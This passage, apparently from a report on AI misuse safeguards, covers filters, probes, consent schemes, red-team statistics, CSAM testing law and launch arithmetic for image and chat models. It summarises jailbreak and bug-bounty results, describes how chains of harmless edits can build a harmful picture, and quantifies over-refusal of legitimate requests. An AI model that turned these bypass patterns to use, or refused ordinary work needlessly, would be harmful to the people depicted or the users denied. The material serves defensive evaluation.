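Requiring more steps doesn't necessarily make an attack much harder either. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps can run a thousand with little extra trouble. A developer should therefore judge a defence by the time, money, skill and data an attacker would need, and assume that the attacker will share the result.

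Weak defences may still deter casual misusers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Unlearning may be worthwhile for that reason, particularly for a developer that discovers only after training that its model can make sexual images. But it shouldn't be used to justify releasing weights that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

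### Deciding what to leave out

Sexual content is usually the easiest thing to give up in a general image model, since users such as designers and teachers mostly don't need it. If a developer removes it before the first release, people can't return to an earlier version that still generates it. Others will probably still make adapters that restore the ability. Removing the ability to depict children as well would leave the model without either of the concepts that combine to make CSAM, but it would affect ordinary users more, since they may well want a picture of a family or a school.

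Specialist knowledge about biological weapons is a better candidate for filtering than knowledge about hacking, because knowing about software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A text model that knew nothing about such flaws would also be worse at writing secure programs. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a milder version of this problem, because it removed many harmless documents along with the relevant ones.

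The provider of a hosted model can restore some of the lost ability for people who need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive documents only when a trusted user is asking. A vaccine researcher could then get useful answers on a subject that was filtered out of the model, while other users would get answers without those documents. The model's ability to use information it is given, elsewhere a weakness, is an advantage here because the provider controls who has access to the database.

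## Filtering requests, uploaded photographs and outputs

Developers rarely remove every unwanted ability from a hosted model before release, so the provider also needs to check what users send in and what the model produces. The provider can run these checks at several points, with different information available at each. A request may seem harmless until the model generates the picture, and recognizing a problem in the picture may require knowing whose photograph it was made from.

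### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a woman and asks an image editor to turn it into a magazine cover. The provider first checks the account, whose owner might be a child or might have uploaded photographs of forty different women that day. Each of those forty requests could look ordinary, so only the account's history would reveal the pattern. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes combining filters on single prompts with classifiers that take context into account. Staff review a case only after a classifier has flagged it, and OpenAI bans offenders and reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC.

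Next, a text classifier checks the wording. This is quick and happens before the provider uses any computing power to generate a picture, but the classifier can't learn anything about the woman from the words "magazine cover".

A separate check examines the uploaded photograph. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends matching uploads against hash lists from NCMEC and the IWF, then using classifiers to look for abuse images not on those lists. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build those classifiers. Developers can train one on real abuse material, but possessing that material is illegal in most cases. They can instead combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, but this can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

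Apparent age also matters when the photograph is legal. At launch, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 used a classifier to detect possible minors in uploads and applied stricter limits to anything users made from those uploads, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Such limits will mistakenly affect some adults, since even the best detector Creţu and colleagues tested often flagged pictures without children. They tested it on captioned web images, so its error rates for uploads could be quite different.

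If the request gets this far, the model may decline it. The model processes the words and the photograph together, so it can decline a combination that separate checks would pass. The output filter then examines the finished picture. Only this check can catch a cover that shows the woman in lingerie when nobody asked for that. But the picture alone doesn't show whether she is the user, a professional model or a colleague who knows nothing about it.

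Even when a filter detects harmful content, the user may still receive it. A chatbot usually shows its answer while it is still writing, so the filter has to reassess the text with every new token and stop the answer partway if necessary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot filters at Anthropic, describes a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Some checks are also too slow to finish before delivery. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning-based safety check asynchronously to avoid delays. If the check finishes after the user has the picture, it can lead to a suspension but can't prevent the harm.

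### Why two filters are worth less than they seem

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 3 percent, or 30,000, are abusive. An output filter that catches 95 percent of the abuse lets 1,500 abusive requests through. If it also blocks 1 percent of the 970,000 legitimate requests, those 9,700 false refusals make up about a quarter of everything it blocks.

That proportion depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only one request in a thousand were abusive, the same filter would block 950 abusive requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, and more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

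Now suppose the provider adds an input filter that catches 80 percent of abusive requests. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the number that get past both is

1,500 × (1 − 0.80) = 300

But this assumes that the input filter catches 80 percent of the requests that the output filter missed. It will usually catch fewer, because some requests are hard for any filter to catch. Suppose 27,000 of the abusive requests are blunt and 3,000 are ambiguous. The table uses invented catch rates that still average 95 percent for the output filter and 80 percent for the input filter.

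| | Blunt requests | Ambiguous requests | All abusive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a day | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Output filter catches | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Input filter catches | 84% | 44% | 80% |
| Missed by the output filter | 270 | 1,230 | 1,500 |
| Missed by both | 43 | 689 | 732 |

More than twice as many requests get past both filters as multiplying their miss rates would predict, because most of the requests the output filter misses are ambiguous, and the input filter is also bad at catching those.

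Filters also make the same mistakes when developers train them on the same examples or give them the same definition of harm. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that, in tests by The Guardian, several chatbots refused some requests to remove a woman's dress but removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits. For a woman who wears a hijab, a picture without it may be a serious violation. If the provider's policy treats the hijab as ordinary clothing, adding more filters based on that policy won't help her.

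Using both filters also increases false refusals. If the input filter also blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, and its mistakes are independent of the output filter's, the daily total rises from 9,700 to about 19,300. The total would be lower if their mistakes overlapped more, because a legitimate request that both filters block counts as one false refusal.

### Measured results for images

OpenAI has published enough detail about one image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (released in April 2026), to check how much its filters overlap. The company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and generated pictures from them before applying the filters. An automated grader judged ten times whether each picture broke the rules. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) gives results for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing.

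| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden, before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures left | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |

In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 forbidden pictures and the prompt filter missed 156. If their mistakes had been independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both filters, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected overlap was 56 and the actual overlap was 58. The excess overlap was therefore mild, probably because one filter examined pictures and the other examined words.

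The model's own training overlapped more with the filters. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, and before filtering it produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as the standard mode. But the filters caught a smaller share of the thinking mode's forbidden pictures, so after filtering both modes delivered forbidden pictures almost equally often. The training may have dealt mainly with requests that the filters would have caught anyway. Some of the pictures that got through may also have been acceptable but mislabelled by the grader, which would make both modes look worse than they are.

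In September, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with its successor, Images 2.5, using a different set of hostile prompts. With all safeguards on, 1.64 percent of the prompts produced a forbidden picture with Images 2.0, 1.09 percent with the newer model Sunburst, and 1.41 percent with another, Flare. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant.

The averages combine subjects with very different results. Assuming every blocked request would have produced a forbidden picture, Sunburst's filters stopped 99.4 percent of the forbidden sexual pictures, but only 78 percent of those meant to help with crimes and other wrongdoing. Nudity is usually visible in the picture, whereas a diagram or a fake document may be harmful only because of how someone plans to use it.

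Even the figure for sexual content is uncertain. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a test of 193 sexual prompts in which Sunburst produced one forbidden picture and Images 2.0 produced four. With one failure in 193 attempts, Sunburst's true failure rate on such prompts could plausibly be as high as about 3 percent. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which also has a system card, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

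Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a false refusal rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether a filter is accurate or just strict, since a filter that blocked every request would also catch all the abuse.

### Video filters, with false refusals counted

OpenAI did publish both rates for Sora 2. It ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model without refusal training and then applied the filters to the videos, so the results exclude the effect of the model's own refusals.

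| Subject | Forbidden videos blocked | Acceptable videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content using a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Other sexual content | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter had both the highest catch rate and the highest rate of false positives, as one would expect from a strict threshold. A strict threshold may be the right choice for this subject. The acceptable videos in the test presumably came close to forbidden subjects, so ordinary users would have a smaller share of their requests blocked.

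These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own policies. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026), a public-health study, compared different companies' image generators on the same requests. The researchers sent each of ten generators 100 requests for pictures on five themes, such as tanning beds being safe or smoking being cool for teenagers, and two reviewers judged every result. Overall, 52 percent of the requests produced a potentially harmful picture, but the rate ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT to 98 percent for Reve.

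The study also tested two video generators. One of them, Sora, produced potentially harmful videos for 52 percent of requests, although the same company makes ChatGPT, so a company's record with one product is poor evidence about another. The study can't show whether Reve's filters failed or Reve had no rule against such pictures. A generator that makes vaping advertisements might also still refuse to undress someone in a photograph. But the gap of 98 percentage points is so wide that a user refused by one product could easily find another.

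Chatbots also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models they tested almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without the researchers needing any tricks.

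### What Anthropic learned from chatbots

The most detailed public research on filters concerns text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its filters, called classifiers, using a "constitution", a plain-language list of what its model may and may not discuss. The list allows explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

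For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary requests, so Anthropic could hardly have released it.

The researchers also used a sample of the testers' attempts to measure the effect of each layer. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them. This rate is surprisingly low, probably because the testers had changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model seldom gave useful detail. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14 percent, then adding an input filter reduced it to 2 percent, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5 percent.

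A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme still turned up one attack method that worked across many questions.

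Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then tried replacing the separate filters with one that assesses the answer together with the question. They reduced the cost by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious conversations to a better one. In the final version, the cheap screen is a *probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations inside the chatbot as it writes:

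score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

The chatbot already computes the activations a₁, a₂ and so on to write its answer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate that the probe requires about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model.

| Filters | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures found | Ordinary requests refused |
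|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing. It adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model, because the probe sends only 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier. Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in false refusals, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

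The evidence on security is weaker because serious failures were rare. The exchange filter's failure rate was less than half the older system's, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in four if the two were equally strong. Together, the three newer systems failed 8 times in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement. However, the testers' rewards and some of their questions also changed between rounds.

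The probe and an ordinary classifier made the same mistakes less often than two ordinary classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no extra computation. A provider adding a second filter should look for one that uses different information from the first, rather than another of the same kind.

A lightweight screen also limits what the better filter can catch, because the better filter only receives what the screen flags, as *Exstill* points out. If the screen flags 98 percent of abusive requests and the better filter catches 95 percent of those, the system catches about 93 percent of all abusive requests. The provider should therefore set the screen to flag generously and leave the final decision to the better filter.

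Some newer filters are language models that reason from a written policy, so a provider could cover a new kind of misuse by editing the policy. But they take more time and computing power than conventional classifiers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. A provider might use a reasoning filter in the first days after a new problem appears, then train a dedicated classifier once it has enough examples.

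### When every edit looks harmless

Users often edit a picture several times, so an image editor can produce a harmful picture from a series of harmless requests. A single question to a chatbot doesn't pose this difficulty. For example, someone might upload a teacher's photograph and ask for a classroom in the background, then a bottle on the desk, then half-closed eyes. None of these requests is objectionable and each changes the picture only slightly, but the final picture makes the teacher look drunk at work.

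A filter that compares each picture only with the previous one will miss harm that builds up over several small edits. If it blocks any change that scores at least 50 points on a scale of harm, and each edit adds 10, it will block nothing, although the total reaches 60 after six edits. To catch this, the filter has to compare the latest picture with the original photograph and check all the user's requests in between.

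The Images 2.5 safeguards check the photograph and the prompt together for malicious edits, but OpenAI gives no results for a series of edits. The best evidence for assessing a whole conversation therefore comes from Anthropic's exchange filter, but that evidence concerns text about weapons.

Longer histories take more computation to check. If the filter re-examines every earlier picture at each step, ten edits require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 picture checks. Checking only the original and the latest picture at each step would require 20 and still catch the change to the teacher. Including the user's written requests adds little computation.

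The provider should also keep the picture's history after a conversation ends. If it watermarks its output, it can recognise the picture when somebody uploads it again, look up the original photograph and continue the history from there.

### Blocking real people or asking for consent

A provider can avoid the question of consent by refusing to edit any photograph of a real person. This protects people well because users can't get around it by rewording a request, but it also prevents them from restoring a grandparent's wedding photograph or changing the background of their own portrait.

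Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 of the million daily requests involve a photograph of a real person, and 4,000 of these are abusive. A filter that catches 95 percent of abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate ones lets 200 abusive edits through and blocks 1,960 legitimate ones. A ban on editing photographs of real people stops all 4,000 abusive edits but also blocks all 196,000 legitimate ones. Compared with the filter, the ban blocks about 970 more legitimate edits for each additional abusive one it stops. That may be justified if the abusive edits are nude pictures of classmates, but not if they are silly pictures of politicians.

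Some providers restrict only images of famous people. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reports that a Google executive asked users in July 2026 what Gemini still did badly, and that the company promised many fixes but kept its limits on celebrity likenesses. Such limits can prevent political fakes and legal complaints from celebrities, but they don't protect people who aren't famous, such as schoolgirls.

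Sora 2 took a third approach at its launch in September 2025. It blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called "cameo", which also let them control how others used their likeness. It did not generate public figures from text or edit uploaded videos, and it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. OpenAI said that filters for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud still applied to people who had opted in. This makes sense, because agreeing to appear in a friend's comedy sketch does not imply consent to nudity.

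A consent system protects people even if they have never heard of the product. However, it makes an old wedding photograph difficult to edit, because a dead grandparent and strangers in the background can't opt in. The provider also has to verify that the person giving consent is the person in the picture. A reasonable compromise for a photo editor would be to allow harmless changes to anyone's picture, such as repairing scratches, and require consent for changes to the body, clothing or situation.

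### Determined users and ordinary ones

In October 2026, Kern reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers could still make new image models from OpenAI and Google produce nudity. This is good evidence that a skilled and patient person can sometimes succeed, but much weaker evidence of how many people will.

If each attempt succeeds 0.52 percent of the time, the rate for sexual prompts in OpenAI's tests of Sunburst, a person who can keep trying needs about 575 requests for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the provider suspends accounts after 20 such requests, the chance falls to 10 percent for each account. This assumes that people don't learn from their failures, though skilled testers do. Still, the difference shows how much suspending accounts adds to filters that are already good.

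Most people will presumably give up long before the twentieth refusal, though nobody seems to have published how many stop after the first. It is somewhat reassuring that researchers could bypass DALL-E 2's filters, yet no large-scale misuse is known.

Even a small failure rate can matter when a system has many ordinary users. If one in 10,000 of the prompts behind OpenAI's three billion weekly images resembled the prompts in its tests, and 1.09 percent of those got through, the system would produce about 3,300 forbidden images a week. The one in 10,000 is a guess, but OpenAI could calculate the real share from its logs. If it published that figure, outsiders would learn more about actual harm than they would from another test with hostile prompts.

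### Legitimate requests that filters block

Complaints about false refusals range from the trivial to the serious. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that a request to add a green tint to an ordinary video was rejected as harmful. Techzine reports that a Google model's stricter filtering disrupted apps in which survivors of abuse record their experiences. One, InnerPiece, became unusable for people with post-traumatic stress because the model treated their accounts as too explicit. A filter that blocks descriptions of sexual violence will block victims as well as people who enjoy the subject, unless it takes the user's purpose into account.

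These cases can't establish how common the problem is, but an average rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If chemistry made up 2 percent of conversations and accounted for the whole increase of 0.38 percentage points, nearly one chemistry conversation in five would be affected. Providers should therefore measure false refusals separately for groups likely to suffer from them, such as nurses, artists and survivors.

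Repeated use also makes a low rate of mistaken refusals more annoying. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of edits at random, someone who makes 20 edits in an afternoon has an 18 percent chance of at least one refusal. After a few such afternoons, the user may well switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

Providers can reduce this harm without letting more abuse through. They can send a doubtful request to a better filter instead of refusing it at once, as Anthropic does. They can also offer a safer version of the request, as the thinking mode in Images 2.0 does. Someone who wanted a fashion picture might then get one with more clothing than planned, which is usually better than an error message. When the system does refuse, it should name the rule that applies and offer a way to appeal, so that staff find out about mistakes the launch tests missed.

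## Testing the safeguards and deciding whether to launch

Before launch, a provider needs to test its safeguards on its own product to find out how often ordinary misusers succeed, how much effort a determined misuser needs, and how many legitimate requests the system refuses. If it plans to publish the weights, it also needs to know what the model can do after fine-tuning.

### How many trials are enough

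Suppose testers send 3,000 abusive requests and none of them produces a forbidden picture. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system produces no forbidden pictures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million abusive requests would produce about 1,000 forbidden pictures. Each failure the testers find raises the limit.

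| Failures in 3,000 trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Forbidden pictures per million abusive requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 6 | 0.39% | 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 5,700 |

A provider can also calculate how many trials it needs from the number of successful abusive requests it can tolerate. If it expects A abusive requests a day and wants to be fairly sure that no more than L of them succeed, it needs about 3A/L trials without a safeguard failure. With 10,000 abusive requests a day and a limit of five successes, it needs 6,000 trials. At a minute each, these would take one person 100 hours, which most companies that can build an image generator can pay for.

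Repeating the same request adds less information than the number of trials suggests, because a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. If testers run each prompt m times, and r measures how alike the results for one prompt are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, running 300 prompts ten times each gives about as much information as 545 independent trials. If no run failed, a failure rate of up to 0.55 percent would still be plausible, compared with 0.10 percent if all 3,000 runs were independent. Writing new prompts is slower than rerunning old ones, but it is usually a better use of the testers' time.

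The total number of trials can also hide how few covered a particular subject. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials involve removing religious clothing, and none of those 30 fail, the true failure rate for such requests could still be about 10 percent.

To measure false refusals, the provider needs a separate sample of legitimate requests. If the system refuses 1 percent of 10,000 of them, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. But if 200 of those requests come from nurses and the system refuses two, the true rate for nurses could plausibly be 3 percent. A provider that cares about a particular group has to collect enough requests from that group to estimate its rate.

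### Why testers' requests differ from real ones

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of what people misusing the generator will send, and they seldom are. Testers usually write prompts designed to provoke a forbidden picture. Real users send slang, misspellings, badly lit photographs and requests in dozens of languages, and many ask for something that sounds mild. Testers also can't upload a photograph of an unwilling classmate, so they have to use photographs of consenting adults or synthetic faces.

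A test can understate or overstate the failure rate if its mix of prompts differs from that of real abusive requests. Suppose a system fails on 0.1 percent of blunt requests and 2 percent of mild-sounding ones. If 70 percent of the test prompts are blunt, the measured failure rate is 0.67 percent. If only 20 percent of real abusive requests are blunt, the actual rate will be 1.62 percent, more than twice as high. If the proportions were reversed, the test would overstate the failure rate.

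Companies have no common set of test requests that would make their results comparable. In the talk *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Portnoff (2025), a researcher at the child-safety group Thorn, lists the lack of standard datasets among the main obstacles to assessing models, along with legal uncertainty about testing image and video generators.

A test that is representative on launch day can also go out of date within hours, because users copy whatever works. If one wording in 2,000 gets past the filters and misusers choose their wordings at random, the failure rate is 0.05 percent. If somebody then posts that wording publicly and a tenth of misusers copy it, the rate rises to about 10 percent, or 200 times the test result, with no change to the filters. Grok's public replies allowed this kind of copying. For a product with a built-in audience, the provider should treat even one wording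 that reliably gets through as a reason to fix the filter, however low the average failure rate is.

Requests from an earlier product or a closed test group are the best guide to what people will ask for. Outside testers help too. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), which describes lessons from a year of working with AI companies, concludes that independent assessments find problems that internal teams overlook.

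### Measuring a determined person's effort

Someone who keeps trying will change tactics after each refusal, so the share of prompts that fail is a poor guide to that person's chances of success. A better test is to give skilled people a fixed number of hours and record when each first gets past the safeguards. If 20 testers each stop at their first success, and six succeed in a total of 150 hours, the average is one success per 25 hours of testing.

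The rule for clean trials also applies to hours of testing. If nobody succeeds in H hours, the average time to a success is probably at least H/3. In Anthropic's first large test of its weapons filters, nobody found a method that worked on all ten questions in more than 3,000 hours, which suggests an average of at least 1,000 hours for people of similar skill. This assumes the chance of success is the same in every hour. The estimate also applies only to the first success, because anyone who reads a published method can repeat it much faster.

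Kamachee and colleagues argue that sending requests to an open-weight model and checking its answers can't fully measure the risk, because people will modify the model. The developer should fine-tune a copy as someone planning to misuse it would, then repeat the tests. It should do this with several budgets, such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000, and report how much of the forbidden ability returns at each.

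The developer should also fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data, because Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. They recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models, so a result good enough for a hosted model may not justify publishing the same model's weights.

OpenAI ran such tests before it released the text model gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not advance the state of the art much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

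The comparison with other open-weight models makes this test useful for a release decision because it estimates what the new model adds to the available substitutes. The test is limited because OpenAI's researchers could only try the methods they knew, while outsiders can keep improving theirs for as long as people use the model. The company also had an interest in the outcome. A developer of image models could run a similar test by measuring how much work it takes to make its model generate sexual images of a consenting adult as well as the open-weight models people already use.

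### Testing for material that nobody may make

A developer can't test for CSAM in the same way, because making it is a crime in many places, even when the aim is to prevent it. Meta says US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create CSAM even to test safety systems (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*). In Britain, testers who produce it by accident risk committing an offence (IWF, 2025). Most companies have instead used methods that AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes as indirect and imperfect.

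One of these methods is to test the component abilities separately. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) suggests checking whether a model can make adult sexual content, including of a specific person, and whether it can make realistic pictures of children. Testers can then use a harmless proxy, such as Creţu and colleagues' pictures of children wearing glasses, to see how well the model combines things it learned separately.

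Component tests are most useful when the model fails one of them. A model that can't depict children at all is unlikely to produce CSAM without fine-tuning. If the model passes both tests, the developer knows that the danger is real but not how often attempts would succeed, which could be one time in three or one in 3,000.

A provider can also test its input filter on written requests with the generator disconnected, so that no picture can result, though it should get legal advice first because some laws cover attempts. This test shows how many of the requests the input filter would stop, but not whether the output filter would catch the rest. Only someone who may lawfully hold abuse images can test an output filter on them. Even with these precautions, a tester may produce something illegal by accident, so Thorn advises developers to write down beforehand how staff should report and preserve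 it.

In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal route for direct testing. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers could make regulations giving authorised testers a defence against the relevant offences. They could also attach conditions and make it a crime to break them, charge fees, and withdraw an authorisation. The defence would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images and, according to a letter from the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, advice on grooming techniques. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, under rules meant to stop the material leaking and to protect the researchers who view it.

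The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. Testers can't rely on the new defence until ministers have made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorised the testers. Before testing, a developer should therefore check with the Home Office whether the defence covers it yet.

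Another part of the Act could make fine-tuning tests legally riskier. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making or adapting a tool for creating CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August. Once it is, a developer that fine-tunes its model to test whether it can make CSAM may be creating such a tool. The Act includes a defence for people who act to prevent crime, but the accused would have to prove it.

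Permission to test helps companies that want to test their models, but it doesn't make companies do so if they would rather not know the results. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but wanted testing to be mandatory. AISI accepts that checking a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models.

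### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues looked for descriptions of safety work in the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos described tests for sexual content and CSAM. The developers of CogVideoX mentioned unspecified tests in an email. None of the reports described a staged release or tests of fine-tuned versions, although the licences for five of the models prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery.

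Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the researchers read only reports in English. But when the researchers wrote to all ten developers, they got one brief reply. Someone choosing between these models would therefore have almost no way to tell which developers had tested their models before release.

Cosmos accounted for 6 percent of the search results in ordinary Reddit forums and less than 0.1 percent in sexual ones. The difference is weak evidence that testing helps, because Nvidia designed Cosmos mainly for training robots and self-driving cars, so people looking for sexual videos had little reason to choose it.

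Larger companies have made public promises about testing. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human began collecting commitments from AI companies to prevent their products from being used to harm children sexually. Signatories promised to test their models throughout development, within the law, and to release them only after evaluating them for child safety. Eleven companies, not including xAI or Alibaba, were taking part by the time of Thorn's first annual report, which covers the year to April 2025.

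Portnoff and Simpson list what eight of the companies reported about testing:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Google | More than 19,000 hostile prompts; more than 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Tested all its models, none of which produced images |
| Meta | Tested as far as the law allows |
| OpenAI | Tested its image, video, audio and text models |
| Mistral AI | Automated tests of its text and multimodal models; another company supplies its image generator |
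| Metaphysic | No consistent testing yet; two trial exercises |
| Civitai, Invoke | Nothing to test, because they don't develop their own models |

None of the eight companies gave a failure rate. Google's testing was extensive by its own numbers, with about 37 responses for every prompt, but Google did not report how many were harmful. The companies reported all this themselves, and Thorn did not check it.

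Civitai's answer shows a gap in the commitment to test, which covers models a company develops but not models it only hosts. Civitai hosts thousands of models made by others, and Thorn later found that model-sharing sites in general weren't consistently evaluating what people uploaded.

Stability AI's promises can be compared with a later release, which is rare. Its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to assessing the models it hosts, for example through hostile testing or phased deployment. Stable Virtual Camera came out in 2025, after the commitments began. Kamachee and colleagues examined the reports for ten video generators, including this one, and found that its report mentioned neither measure. Stability AI may have described its tests elsewhere, since it also publishes an annual transparency report, but people who download a model are more likely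 to read the documents that come with it.

More detailed guidance has followed. An international standard that Thorn helped to draft went to a ballot in autumn 2025, and Thorn and AISI published a joint safety protocol that December. Outsiders will learn little about a particular product from either unless companies also publish the numbers of trials and failures and the share of legitimate requests refused.

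### A launch decision

Suppose a company wants to launch an app that makes pictures and edits photographs. It expects 500,000 image requests a day, and expects 1 percent of them, or 5,000, to be attempts to make intimate images of someone who hasn't consented. Its testers found six failures in 3,000 realistic trials, so the company assumes a failure rate of 0.4 percent, the rounded upper limit from the first table. It thinks it would need three days to notice a serious problem and withdraw the feature.

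expected harm = abusive requests per day × failure rate × days to withdraw

5,000 × 0.004 × 3 = 60 harmful pictures

Before the tests, the company had decided not to launch if it expected more than 50. It had also prepared a second forecast in case the app became popular, with five times as many requests and twice the share of abuse. That forecast gives 600 harmful pictures, so the launch fails on both. The company considers three changes:

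| Plan | Abusive requests a day | Failure rate | Days to withdraw | Harmful pictures expected | If the app becomes popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | 5,000 | 0.4% | 3 | 60 | 600 |
| Delay six weeks to improve the filters and hire night staff | 5,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Remove photo editing | 1,000 | 0.4% | 3 | 12 | 120 |
| Cap the first stage at 50,000 images a day | 500 | 0.4% | 3 | 6 | 12 |

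The company has to use the delay to gather evidence as well as improve the filters. To justify assuming a failure rate of 0.2 percent, it could run 6,000 new trials and find no more than six failures. It should also repeat the test for false refusals. If the stricter filters refuse 3 percent of legitimate requests instead of 1 percent, they will block another 9,900 a day.

Removing photo editing helps because, in this example, four-fifths of the abusive requests start from an uploaded photograph. It is the quickest change, and the company can add the feature later. But many people may want the app mainly to edit their own pictures, and the remaining abusive requests could still produce too many harmful pictures if the app became popular.

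Only the cap keeps the expected harm below 50 in both forecasts, because it limits the number of requests however popular the app becomes. The share of abuse can still rise, which is why the last figure is 12 and not 6. If the company combines the cap with the delay, it can expect one or two harmful pictures before it could withdraw the feature. It can then calculate how far to expand:

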